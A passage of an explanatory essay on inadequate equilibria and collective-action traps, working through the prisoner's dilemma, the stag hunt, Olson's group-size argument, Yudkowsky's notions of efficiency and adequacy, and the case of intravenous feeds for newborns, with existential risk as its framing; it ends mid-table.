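# Adequate and Inadequate Equilibria: Can Institutions Coordinate on Existential Risk?

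## Why groups settle on outcomes that nobody wants

An inadequate equilibrium is a stable situation in which a society fails at something many of its members want, and nobody can improve matters by acting alone. Fishing fleets that empty a sea are one example, and countries that match each other's weapons purchases when all of them would rather spend the money at home are another. The people involved may be well informed and even agree on what a better outcome would look like, but they stay where they are because none of them has a better move given what the others are doing. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and from the economics of shared goods. It matters for existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because protection against them depends on many governments and companies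 at once, and each has some reason to leave the effort to the others.

### Two games that differ in one number

Take two actors, which may be people, firms or states. Each can cooperate, meaning that it bears a cost or holds back for the sake of a shared result, or it can defect. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, gives payoffs for two such games that are identical except for one entry. Written out for both sides (your payoff first, the other side's second, higher is better), they look like this:

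| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| You defect | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Assurance game | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| You defect | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

The entry that changes is the reward for defecting against someone who cooperates: 4 in the first game, 2 in the second.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 2 rather than 1 if it defects). Both therefore defect and get 2, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no actor gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. It is also Pareto-dominated, meaning that another available outcome is better for at least one actor and worse for none. The first term describes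 whether an outcome is stable and the second whether a better one is available, and neither determines the other.

The assurance game has two Nash equilibria, one where everyone cooperates and one where everyone defects, because each player does best to match the other. The first Pareto-dominates the second. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a deer only if all of them keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Skyrms uses rowing boats to contrast it with the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, two men sit side by side with one oar each, and a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles. In the prisoner's dilemma, each man has his own pair of oars, and both are so tired that each would rather not row whatever the other does, though both would prefer getting home to camping on the shore.

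The difference between the two games matters once the two sides start talking. Suppose you think the other side will cooperate with probability *p*. In the assurance game, cooperating is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and defecting is always worth 2, so you should cooperate if *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is still worth 1 + 2*p*, but defecting is worth 2 + 2*p*, which is one point more however much you trust the other side. Two governments in that position can exchange promises and believe each other entirely, yet each would still get 4 by breaking its promise and 3 by keeping it. They need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for defection worth more than one point. In the assurance game, each side only needs good reason to expect the other to cooperate.

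*The Stag Hunt*, a lecture by Skyrms (2001), sets the payoffs at 3 for hunting hare, 4 for sharing a stag and 0 for hunting stag alone. Both hunters do best by sharing a stag, but each should hunt stag only if the chance that the other will join exceeds 75 per cent. Coordination is harder in larger groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a shared meadow, while for a thousand people it is "very difficult, and indeed impossible". Suppose the work fails unless everyone joins in, and each person independently turns up with the same probability. With Skyrms's payoffs, joining is the better choice only if that probability exceeds 75 per cent in a group of two, about 97 per cent in a group of ten and about 99.97 per cent in a group of a thousand.

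In another version, hare hunters do a little better when the others hunt stags, because that leaves more hares. Skyrms still counts this as a stag hunt, but talk is less useful in it, because someone who plans to hunt hares now wants you to believe they will hunt stags. Hunters then need a firmer basis for trust than a promise, such as being able to see what the other hunter is doing. People often disagree about which of the two tables describes a real rivalry.

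### Public goods and the size of the group

Most situations of interest involve more than two players and a benefit that several of them share. A public good is one that a group cannot feasibly withhold from any member once some members have it, such as national defence, clean air or a lighthouse. Someone who enjoys it without helping to produce it is free riding. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity gives the conditions under which free riding becomes a threat. What each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on anyone else's. Each member can then reason that the group will either produce the good without their help or fail to produce it even with their help.

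In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) used this reasoning to challenge a common assumption in the social sciences, that people with a shared interest will tend to act on it. He argued that a member who receives a fraction *F* of a good's benefit will pay for the good alone if *F* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *V* is the good's value to the whole group and *C* is its cost.

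Suppose a flood wall costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to the district behind it. With five equal landowners, each stands to gain 200, so any one of them would build the wall alone if necessary. With fifty equal landowners, each stands to gain only 20, so none will build it alone, although the wall is worth ten times its price. If one of the fifty owns 30 per cent of the land, that owner gains 300 and will build the wall, while the other forty-nine pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The wall will probably also be too low, because the large landowner stops adding height when the next addition costs more than 30 per cent of its benefit to the district.

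Olson used "privileged" for a group in which at least one member would pay the whole cost alone. An "intermediate" group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice who is contributing, and it may or may not act. In a "latent" group, one person's contribution makes no perceptible difference to anyone, so nobody reacts to its absence. Latent groups act only under coercion or when contributors get a separate reward that others do not. It also costs more to find the members of a larger group, bargain with them and run an organisation.

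Olson argued that the fear of leading others to quit gives a sensible member a reason to contribute only if others would notice them quitting, and in a large group they wouldn't. His best evidence is taxation. States can call on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and they supply services that everyone needs, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

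Olson's argument is less bleak for international problems than a count of nearly two hundred countries suggests. Collective action depends on how unequal the members are and whether they can see each other's conduct, and a few states are very large. Olson thought his reasoning could help explain why big countries seemed to carry more than their share of the burden of the United Nations and NATO, and why both bodies constantly complained of being short of money. The theory therefore allows for collective action among states, but predicts that there will be too little of it and that a few states will carry a disproportionate share of the burden.

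It also assumes that people are self-interested, which is only roughly true. Cullity notes that people want to think well of themselves and have others think well of them, which helps cooperation, though in experiments this effect fades as groups grow. But people also dislike being a "sucker", which can stop them from contributing even when they would benefit from it. Not every free-rider problem is a prisoner's dilemma, either. Someone might dodge the taxes that fund a police force of thousands, but gladly join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police. Contributing is worthwhile for that person only when few others do it.

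### The overgrazed pasture

Some shared goods already exist, and the group's problem is to avoid using them up. In 1832 William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, asked why cattle on common land were "so puny and stunted" (Econlib, *Tragedy of the Commons*). The biologist Garrett Hardin made Lloyd's answer famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). In Hardin's example, a pasture open to all already carries as many animals as it can feed. A herdsman who adds one more keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain Hardin put at nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals.

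Hardin's figures are schematic, and the problem is clearer if the damage is larger than the gain. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and each extra animal brings its owner 1 but does 2 worth of harm, split evenly among the ten. A herdsman who adds an animal gains 1 and loses 0.2, so he comes out 0.8 ahead whatever the others do. But if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 2, so each ends up 1 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, in which holding back is the contribution that others free ride on.

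Hardin's main subject was population growth, and his remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", meaning rules that bind everyone and are adopted by the people they bind. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that he had underrated what users can arrange among themselves, using examples of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had kept going for generations. His arithmetic still holds for the case he described, a pasture without rules.

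Even so, it covers only cases in which the people who do the damage also suffer from it. Cullity illustrates this limit with climate change, which is a free-rider problem among nations that persist over time, since they all end up worse off than if they had all cut emissions. It may not be one among living individuals, because the old and rich can leave most of the harm to people who come after them. An agreement among themselves would not obviously make them better off.

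### Where the vocabulary comes from

These are all collective-action traps, in which individually sensible choices add up to an outcome the group would reject. Scholars also speak of social dilemmas, which *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* defines as games with at least one Nash equilibrium that is worse for everybody than some other outcome. Outside universities, much of the vocabulary comes from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whose *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) named the whole family of traps after a devouring god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. One of his examples is an imaginary country where every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and where everyone must unite to kill anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. All of them hate the arrangement and no tyrant imposes it, but nobody can safely be the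 first to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, introduced the term "inadequate" in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* and tied it to what a system achieves with the resources it consumes. Neither work added to the mathematics, but they gave people a way to discuss very different failures, in medicine, science or arms control, as cases of the same problem.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander's picture is too dark because it seems to assume that people are 100 per cent selfish, and suggests that 95 per cent would be low enough for niceness to win. We can check this against the first table by reading the remaining 5 per cent as the weight a player gives to the other side's payoff. Cooperating there lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 2, so the player would have to care about the other side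 more than half as much as about themselves. A weight of 5 per cent is enough only when a contribution gives others more than twenty times what the contributor loses. Some public goods may meet that standard, but in the two-person game the ratio is only two.

### When there is no second round

An older and better reason for hope is that people usually meet again. Skyrms shows how this changes the prisoner's dilemma above. Suppose each round has a 60 per cent chance of being followed by another, which makes two and a half rounds on average. Players choose between always defecting and a "trigger" strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects and then never cooperates again. Two trigger players get 3 a round each, or 7.5 in total. Someone who always defects against a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 a round thereafter, for a total of 7, while the trigger player gets 4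 in total. Two constant defectors get 5 each. The best response to a trigger player is now to play trigger too, and the best response to a defector is to defect. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which players who trust each other to cooperate do best by cooperating.

With these payoffs, the original dilemma returns if the chance of another round drops below one half. Suppose each round also carries a one-in-five risk of a disaster that ends the game, whatever the players do. The chance of another round then falls from 60 per cent to 48, and a promise alone is again worth nothing.

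The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for threats of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that left no survivors would qualify, and so would a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The Black Death and the two world wars do not, because humanity recovered from them. Rivals may face each other many times before an existential disaster, in negotiations or in successive stages of an arms race, so repeated dealings can still encourage some cooperation. But institutions have mostly improved after failing. People set quotas after overfishing and built walls after floods, and they could do so because they had survived. The question is whether institutions can escape a collective-action trap when there would be no chance to recover from the failure and try again.

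## Efficient, inexploitable and adequate: three different standards

When an arrangement seems bad for nearly everyone but nobody has fixed it, you might suspect that it isn't as bad as it looks. Economists reason this way about share prices, and they are usually right. Yudkowsky's book asks how far the same reasoning extends to universities, hospitals and governments. In its preface, which is reprinted in part in *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, Yudkowsky calls the subject "a generalized notion of efficient markets". He argues that a price can be wrong without anyone being able to profit from the error, and that a system full of clever, competitive people can still do its job very badly.

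### Prices that nobody can outguess

A price is efficient if you cannot predict its average change. Suppose a share has a 30 per cent chance of rising by $10, a 20 per cent chance of falling by $15, and otherwise stays where it is. You know it is more likely to rise than to fall, but your expected gain is $3 minus $3, or zero. (Economists also allow for the extra return that investors get for bearing risk.) An efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong, and it need not be fair, since a wage of $9 an hour can be efficient whether or not the worker deserves more.

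Efficiency in this sense depends on who is predicting. A company's finance director may know that its shares are about to fall, even though the price is efficient relative to you and everyone you know. Efficiency also varies within a single market. The economist Robert Shiller (2014) quotes Paul Samuelson's view that the stock market is "micro efficient but macro inefficient". Individual companies' share prices mostly follow real news about their future dividends, while the market as a whole can drift too high or too low for years.

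### Overpriced houses in Boomville

A market is inexploitable if you cannot knowably gain much more from it than other people do. Every efficient market is inexploitable, but so are some inefficient ones. Yudkowsky's example is Boomville, an imaginary town with 100,000 houses, where 10,000 come up for sale each year. Twenty thousand optimists believe that prices there can only go up. Ten thousand fund managers think the shale-oil business may collapse and take house prices down with it. The managers can refuse to buy, but they cannot short-sell a house, which would mean borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back after the price drops. The optimists therefore bid against each other until half of them give up.

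The managers' opinion has little effect on the price because they can't short-sell houses. Suppose they think a house is worth $200,000, while 20,000 optimists would pay amounts spread evenly between $300,000 and $500,000. Ten thousand optimists will pay $400,000 or more, so the 10,000 houses sell for about $400,000. The price would be the same with a million fund managers, because declining to buy doesn't put more houses on the market. If the managers could short-sell 10,000 houses, there would be 20,000 for sale and the price would drop to $300,000. They would still expect to make $100,000 on each further sale, so they would keep selling until the price came close to $200,000.

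Houses in Boomville can stay overpriced, but they don't stay underpriced for long, because any investor can buy an underpriced house. This makes it hard to make money there by buying cleverly, though a careless buyer can easily lose it. Only people who already own a house can profit from knowing that prices are too high, by selling it.

Real housing markets look much like this. Shiller and his colleague Karl Case built an index of American house prices from repeat sales of the same homes, and found that prices tend to rise for years and then fall for years. Shiller attributes this partly to the high cost of trading houses and the difficulty of short-selling them. In 2006 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched futures contracts on house prices in ten cities, which gave sceptics a way to bet against a city's housing market. Few people traded them, and eight years later Shiller still described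 real estate markets as "wildly inefficient all over the world".

Fees can also keep a wrong price from being corrected. At one point in the 2016 American presidential election, the odds on the betting site PredictIt implied that Hillary Clinton had a 60 per cent chance of winning, while those on Betfair, a larger site, implied 80 per cent. PredictIt allowed a bet of at most $850 on one contract, which had an expected profit of about $283 if Betfair's odds were right. Yudkowsky reckoned that PredictIt's fees and his income tax would leave him little more than $30 of that, which wasn't worth the trouble.

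Yudkowsky knew of no standard economic term for markets that are inefficient but inexploitable. The term "limits to arbitrage" comes close. *A survey of behavioral finance* (Barberis and Thaler, 2003) uses it for the difficulty rational traders have in undoing the mispricing that less rational traders cause.

### Lives per dollar

Both of these standards concern what an individual can gain. People often use them to judge whether a whole system works, and Scott Alexander's review of the book (*Book Review*, Slate Star Codex, 2017) shows how that goes wrong. A $20 note won't lie on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week, because thousands of people pass it and any of them would pick it up. By the same logic, a city full of rich people who love Thai food will have a Thai restaurant. But this logic also wrongly implies that American cities have good public transport, since otherwise an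 entrepreneur would have built something better and made a fortune. Carried far enough, it implies that nothing can be bad anywhere. It fails because someone who improves a city's buses may collect very little of what the improvement is worth to everyone else, whereas whoever picks up the note keeps the full $20.

Yudkowsky therefore adds adequacy, which measures how well a system turns one thing into another. He calls a part of society adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000, or $10 a life, if it has already taken every obvious opportunity to do so. A health service could meet this standard and still be inadequate at $50 a life, if it had overlooked a vaccine that would save lives for $40 each. The claim that a system is "inadequate" is therefore incomplete without a rate.

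Inexploitability concerns a single unit, such as dollars, while adequacy concerns the ratio between two, such as lives saved per dollar. Many charities achieve little with each dollar, so a careful new charity could reasonably expect to achieve more. But it should not expect to raise more money than the others, because they all compete hard for donations and donors may not choose charities by what they achieve per dollar.

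### Why one altruist is sometimes enough

Yudkowsky uses a deliberately crude model of academic research to show how an inadequate system can persist. A project goes ahead only if a researcher wants to do it and a grantmaker wants to fund it. Researchers want citations, and enough of them are looking for projects that somebody is virtually certain to take any visible one offering two citations per workday, such as eighty citations for forty days' work. The average paper may earn citations at a far lower rate, perhaps ten for a year's work.

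Suppose first that the grantmakers are benevolent and will fund any project that produces a quality-adjusted life-year (the equivalent of one year of life in full health) for $100. One project would produce 1,000 healthy years per dollar but hardly any citations, so no researcher applies for the money. This is the system's only fault, and a single altruist can repair it. A researcher who is willing to lose some citations takes the project and gets the grant. The next altruist takes the next best project, at 500 healthy years per dollar, and the worst of the waste soon disappears.

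Now suppose that the grantmakers want prestige instead. Yudkowsky measures prestige in "microHawkings". He assumes that some funder will always pay $50,000 to associate itself with Stephen Hawking, so a dollar buys 20 microHawkings. Projects that offer two citations a day and 20 microHawkings a dollar go ahead, however little they help patients. A project that would produce 100 healthy years per dollar but few citations and no prestige doesn't get done, because an altruistic researcher can't find a funder for it and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher.

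The second fault makes a large difference even if altruists are fairly common. Suppose one in a hundred researchers and one in a hundred funders are altruists, and researchers and funders meet at random. If only the researchers are at fault, one meeting in a hundred can produce the valuable project, but if the funders are at fault too, only one in ten thousand can.

Yudkowsky admits that the argument is incomplete, since researchers and funders are not matched nearly as efficiently as buyers and sellers of shares. The argument also doesn't show that the project is impossible. Two altruists who found each other could go ahead, so their difficulty resembles the assurance game. A very rich funder might manage alone by paying researchers enough to make up for the lost citations, and Yudkowsky limits his pessimism to "individual non-billionaires".

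In *Essay backup*, the economist Arnold Kling gives a historical example with the same structure. In the 1960s the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses listed homosexuality as a disorder. A psychologist who declined to treat it would have seemed unprofessional, and gay people had good reason to seek treatment or hide, and little reason to insist publicly that they were healthy. Each group's behaviour made it harder for the other to change, and Kling adds that clergy, judges and legislators had to change their behaviour too. The equilibrium did eventually change, so a system that depends on several groups changing can still improve, though it is harder to change.

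### The Free Energy Fallacy

Yudkowsky borrows the phrase "free energy" from physics for gains that people in a system want and nobody has yet taken. An efficient market has none, because traders have already acted on every price change they could predict. His model of research has none either, because researchers compete for citations and grants as fiercely as traders compete for money, and have used up every easy way of getting them. Opportunities to benefit patients remain, because researchers aren't competing for those.

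The Free Energy Fallacy is the belief that you could take over such a system by doing its official job better. Yudkowsky imagines a system that is supposed to cook omelettes but makes terrible ones. A newcomer with a better recipe expects to be welcomed, but the researchers have no time to try it because they spend all their hours on papers for prestigious journals. The journals receive far more papers than they can print, and favour authors from well-known institutions. The funders may wish the omelettes were better, but backing an unknown cook could end their careers. A better recipe might help someone who was already succeeding at everything else.

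This explains how a system can waste enormous opportunities while everyone in it is working as hard as they can. It also suggests that slack makes reform easier. Briefly after the Second World War, American science received money faster than universities could train new scientists, so researchers could pursue ideas simply because they liked them.

Some improvements don't require anyone else's cooperation. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression that the usual treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, didn't relieve. He hung more than a hundred LED bulbs around their flat, and reports that this mostly cured her. He roughly estimates that, if it worked in general, it might help 3 per cent of Americans at about $1,000 each. He didn't try to persuade researchers to study it, because he thought that whatever had kept them from trying it would probably still stop them.

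The economist Robin Hanson accepts that individuals can often beat expert advice in this way. But in *Why Be Contrarian?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that if your advantage comes from acting directly, it shouldn't help much when you have to work through institutions yourself. This matters a great deal for existential risk, because preventing a nuclear war requires working through institutions, unlike treating winter depression at home.

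### Adequate compared with what?

Almost any institution looks poor beside an ideal one. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach, which compares real institutions with an ideal and concludes that they are inefficient if they fall short. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces the passage. Demsetz wanted people to compare real institutions with each other, and he named three mistakes that the nirvana approach encourages: the "grass is greener" fallacy (the alternative looks good because nobody has seen it fail), the "free lunch" fallacy (the alternative will cost nothing) and the "people could be different" fallacy (everyone will behave better under the new rules). Ronald Coase had made a similar demand in 1964, which an account of institutional economics on FindLaw summarises as asking whether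 anyone can devise a feasible alternative.

One criticism of adequacy is that the standard can be too demanding to be useful. The existence of murder, for example, doesn't show that a society is inadequate. Every murder is, in a sense, a missed chance to save a life without spending anything, since the murderer only had to do something else, but stopping all murders might take constant surveillance and a police officer on every corner, which most people would not accept. You can also always imagine a civilisation wiser than your own. By that measure every society in history has been inadequate, so the term doesn't distinguish between them.

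Yudkowsky's formal definition partly meets the objection. It requires a set of strategies that the people in the system could pursue, and it mainly covers cases where many of them would prefer the better result. But it doesn't mention the effort needed to get everyone to change strategy, which is most of the effort in solving many collective problems.

The opposite mistake is to treat every obstacle to change as a cost. Whatever exists then counts as the best available, because people would already have adopted any better arrangement that was worth the trouble. This is another form of Alexander's proof that nothing can be bad anywhere. We can avoid it by counting the real resources that a change would use up, such as those spent on negotiating, monitoring and enforcing it, but leaving out each member's belief that the others won't move. In an assurance game that belief is the whole problem,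 and correcting it may take very few resources.

The flood wall from the previous section costs 100 and is worth 1,000 to the district. If collecting a compulsory levy to fund it would cost another 50, the district could be 850 better off, so its failure to build the wall is inadequate. If collecting the levy would cost 950, building the wall would leave the district 50 worse off. The missing wall would then be unfortunate but not inadequate, because nobody could offer a better arrangement.

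### Is this anything more than economics?

Most of the explanations in Yudkowsky's book come from economics, as he says himself. Economists already study market failures, principal-agent problems (in which someone acting on your behalf has different interests from yours) and public choice (how self-interest shapes the conduct of voters, politicians and officials). On Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that economists would speak of "inefficient equilibria". He finds little especially original in this part of the book, though he calls the discussion excellent. Slate Star Codex is a little more generous, and describes the book as combining economic orthodoxies and original concepts into a useful set of tools.

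Hanson seems right about the causes, but the vocabulary adds a way to state the complaint. A textbook market failure is a departure from an ideal market, so calling something a market failure invites Demsetz's objection. A claim of inadequacy has to name a rate, such as a life saved for $50, and anyone can then check whether there is a known way to achieve it that people aren't using. Such a claim can also be made about a ministry, a scientific field or a group of states, where there may be no market. The vocabulary also separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether a system could do better and whether you could gain by improving it.

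### A story for every failure

Yudkowsky warns that if you have even slightly too little self-scepticism, you can easily point to bad incentives and argue that almost anything is inadequate. He writes that "Find one thing to deride, conclude inadequacy" is not a good rule. For example, the financial system is broken in many ways, but you still can't double your money by trading large American shares. He thinks it would be equally wrong to distrust all such arguments, because many systems really are inadequate.

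Economists had a similar problem with transaction costs, the costs of making and enforcing agreements. Williamson (2009) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that once economists took these costs seriously, they found them everywhere and could use them to explain any situation after the fact, so the idea acquired a "well deserved bad name". Williamson thought that economists had to show that a cost differed between the arrangements being compared, not just that it was large, and that the theory had to make testable predictions. His own theory predicted that firms would tend to buy standard parts from outsiders, but make a part themselves when producing it required equipment that was of little use for anything else.

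Boomville passes a test like Williamson's. If the lack of short-selling keeps house prices too high, there should be many overpriced houses and few bargains, and prices should be more accurate in markets where short-selling is easy. The model of researchers and grantmakers is less well supported. It predicts that nobody will do work that brings neither citations nor prestige, however useful it is, but its rates are invented, and Yudkowsky presents it only as a toy model.

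The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, doubts that most failures need such an explanation. When he fought with bureaucracies that made his life miserable for no reason, he found that about two thirds of the time, one person could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. This is one man's recollection, and the officials may have had reasons he couldn't see, such as fear of blame for bending a rule. But it suggests first checking whether one person could fix the problem without making anyone worse off. If so, there is no equilibrium to explain, and replacing that person may be enough.

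Another review, Bayesian Investor's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), published in the same month as the book, argues that if the average voter could easily see how to solve these problems, somebody would probably have solved them. People who claim to have spotted one therefore need decent evidence that they are better than average at the relevant skills. This demand is reasonable when the solution is hard to see, but less so when many people can see it and none of them can act on it alone.

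Yudkowsky's experiment with the light bulbs shows that some checks can take little money or effort. He searched online for earlier trials and found none, then bought a used book on winter depression for $6 in case he had missed something. He also guessed that American shops were overcharging for bulbs, but one order of cheaper bulbs from Hong Kong showed him he was wrong, because they were dim and poorly coloured. He may have been wrong about the treatment's novelty too, since a reader later pointed him to a blogger who had already tried brighter lights and written about the results.

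For existential risks, the useful standard is whether the actors could feasibly do better by their own goals. An equilibrium is inadequate if the people and organisations in it could use the abilities they already have to reach an outcome that many of them would count as better, even after accounting for what it takes to make and enforce an agreement. Some of them may still lose. Researchers who are unusually good at collecting citations, for example, might lose from a reform that rewarded cures. The shared goal can also be a weak one. Most researchers would cure winter depression if they could do it by pressing a button, though few would give up a career for it, so a reform that made cures good for a career would serve a goal they already have. But they do need to have the goal already. If two governments understand that a weapon could destroy them both, and each would still rather keep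 it than see both give it up, a better way to coordinate won't help unless somebody first changes what the governments want.

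## What keeps an inadequate equilibrium in place

Yudkowsky uses the treatment of newborn babies to show why bad arrangements last, even though everyone treating the babies wants them to live. Some babies have too little working intestine to digest food, so hospitals feed them through a vein. From 1961 the fat in these feeds came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed severe liver disease. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that doctors had known for years of a better fat, made from fish oil, but that American babies were still dying because nobody in the system could make the switch.

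Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three families. Decision-makers may gain nothing by deciding well. They may lack knowledge that somebody else has, because they can't tell that person apart from everyone else who claims to know something. Or the system may have settled into one stable state when a better one exists, and nobody can move it there alone. He admits that he plays "fast and loose" to fit everything in. For instance, he files officials' irrationality under missing knowledge, because someone who sees their mistake could tell them, but they have no reason to trust that person over the five hundred other people trying to influence them.

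### Soybean oil and fish oil

The body needs DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid. Soybean oil contains a different omega-3, which the body converts into DHA very inefficiently. It also contains a lot of omega-6, which slows the conversion further. According to Yudkowsky, the feed was flawed because its designers matched the total fat in breast milk but didn't distinguish between types of fat.

His figures come from *Parenteral fish oil improves outcomes in patients with parenteral nutrition-associated liver injury* (2009), a trial in 42 infants who had developed cholestasis (reduced bile flow, which damages the liver) while on soybean oil. After doctors switched them to fish oil, three died and one had a liver transplant, just under 10 per cent in total. Among 49 similar infants who stayed on soybean oil, 12 died and six had transplants, a total of 37 per cent. The doctors didn't assign infants to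 groups at random, and they knew which fat each infant was getting, so other differences in care could explain part of the gap. The gap was still large enough to justify a bigger trial quickly.

According to Yudkowsky, only Boston Children's Hospital could supply the fish-oil feed in 2012, and nobody could legally sell it across state lines. By 2016, a doctor could apply for an emergency permit for an individual baby after liver damage had begun. Access may have been wider than he thought, since Texas Medical Center's *New drug helps reverse liver damage in preemies* (2018) reports that Texas Children's Hospital had treated nearly 300 babies with the fish-oil feed, Omegaven, over the previous decade.

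### Decisions that cost the person who makes them

A doctor who gave a baby an unapproved feed could lose their job, and a hospital that kept the doctor on could face a lawsuit. If the baby lived, neither would get any reward. Few people would blame a doctor for a death on the standard feed, so one death on the unapproved feed could be worse for the doctor than several on the standard one.

Patients could correct this if they chose hospitals by results, but most American hospitals didn't publish any. The first hospital to publish its death rate would be showing patients an alarming number with nothing to compare it to, while its competitors could keep reassuring patients without publishing theirs.

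Laws can have the same fault. Suppose a licensing rule costs ten million customers $1 each and brings a thousand practitioners $9,000 each. The rule causes a net loss of $1 million, but the practitioners have a strong reason to lobby for it, and no customer has much reason to fight it. The small group wins, as in Olson's logic of collective action.

### Alarms and used cars

A few people who knew about the fish oil raised the alarm. Yudkowsky uses the "lemons" problem, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, to explain why this achieved so little. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, a car with a hidden fault, but the buyer doesn't. Suppose a sound car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a lemon is worth $2,000, and a quarter of the cars for sale are lemons. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $8,000. If owners of sound cars won't sell for less than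 $9,000, they withdraw, only lemons remain, and the price falls to $2,000. Honest sellers and willing buyers both lose. A seller can't fix this by insisting that the car is sound, because the owner of a lemon would say the same.

Alarms compete for attention in a similar way. Suppose an official needs a week to investigate an alarm, and finding a genuine problem is worth ten weeks of work. Investigating is worthwhile if more than one alarm in ten is genuine. With 20 genuine alarms and 80 false ones, one in five is genuine, so investigating is well worth the time. If the number of false alarms grows to 300, only one in sixteen is genuine, and a sensible official stops reading them. People with real evidence then give up, while those who enjoy being indignant carry on, so the share of genuine alarms falls further. The feeding problem was also unlikely to attract public anger, because it had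 no villain and took some biochemistry to understand.

The comparison with cars is imperfect, because a buyer can pay a mechanic to inspect the car. A large clinical trial can check a medical warning in the same way. But somebody has to gain enough from the trial to pay for it, so knowledge often fails to spread because nobody is sufficiently rewarded for testing it.

### Better states that nobody can reach alone

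Failure to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is unsurprising, since mutual cooperation there isn't stable. Yudkowsky is more frustrated by systems that resemble the assurance game, where the better outcome would last if people could reach it.

Craigslist, a crude American website for classified advertisements, is his simplest example. Buyers and sellers each use it because the other group is there. If a rival site were 20 per cent better for any given number of users, and what a seller got from a site were proportional to its share of buyers, switching would benefit a seller only once more than 45 per cent of buyers had moved. Even a site twice as good would need a third of them. Craigslist overcame this obstacle by starting in San Francisco, where it needed only enough buyers and sellers for one city.

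Scientific journals work in much the same way, except that people exchange prestige. Hiring committees look for papers in prestigious journals because the best researchers publish there, and the best researchers publish there because hiring committees look for those papers. A committee that gave equal weight to obscure journals would tend to hire weaker candidates, and a researcher who chose an obscure journal would damage their career. Economists call this a signalling equilibrium because the journal's name is evidence of quality that people can't easily observe. Publishers such as Elsevier could therefore keep raising their prices, even though unpaid volunteers did the reviewing and editing. An editor who left alone would have changed nothing, but in a few cases a whole editorial board resigned together and took its field to a new journal.

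The journals also prefer discoveries to replications. A researcher who spent years confirming the fish-oil result in a large trial would have less to show a hiring committee than one who had published several small, new findings. An editor who demanded replications would lose the most exciting papers to competing journals.

Some equilibria persist because of what people believe about other people's beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, in a world where people say that the best founders have red hair. A company needs several rounds of funding before it can support itself. Suppose every investor knows that hair colour is irrelevant, but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the investors in any later round will turn down a blond founder. With three rounds to come, a blond founder has a one-in-eight chance of getting through all of them. Even an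 unprejudiced investor should therefore offer much less, and each refusal looks to everyone else like evidence that the prejudice is real. The investor can't wait ten years to be proved right, as someone who buys an undervalued share can, because a company that misses a round of funding goes bankrupt. Yudkowsky reports that some venture capitalists agree that this describes their business, while others explain its faults differently.

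Voters face the same difficulty under first-past-the-post, the system in which each voter names one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins. Suppose 40 per cent of voters like Alice best, and the other 60 per cent prefer Carol to Bob and Bob to Alice. If those 60 per cent all vote for Carol, she wins. But if they expect each other to vote for Bob, anyone who votes for Carol wastes their vote and makes it slightly easier for Alice to win. So they all vote for Bob, and he wins. If Alice's supporters also prefer Carol to Bob, every voter would have been happier with Carol than with Bob.

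Yudkowsky thinks something similar limits which policies politicians will discuss. Journalists treat an unusual proposal as a blunder because they expect voters to reject it, so politicians avoid it, and their silence makes it look unelectable. He argues this is why American politicians took up gay marriage so suddenly after public opinion had shifted slowly for years. The explanation is plausible, though he offers it after the event. It implies that an equilibrium held by beliefs can look solid until shortly before it collapses.

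### Which cause stopped whom

In the feeding case, Yudkowsky sees different obstacles in front of different people:

| Who | What stood in their way | Family of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors and hospitals | Dismissal or a lawsuit for using an unapproved feed | Deciders don't benefit |
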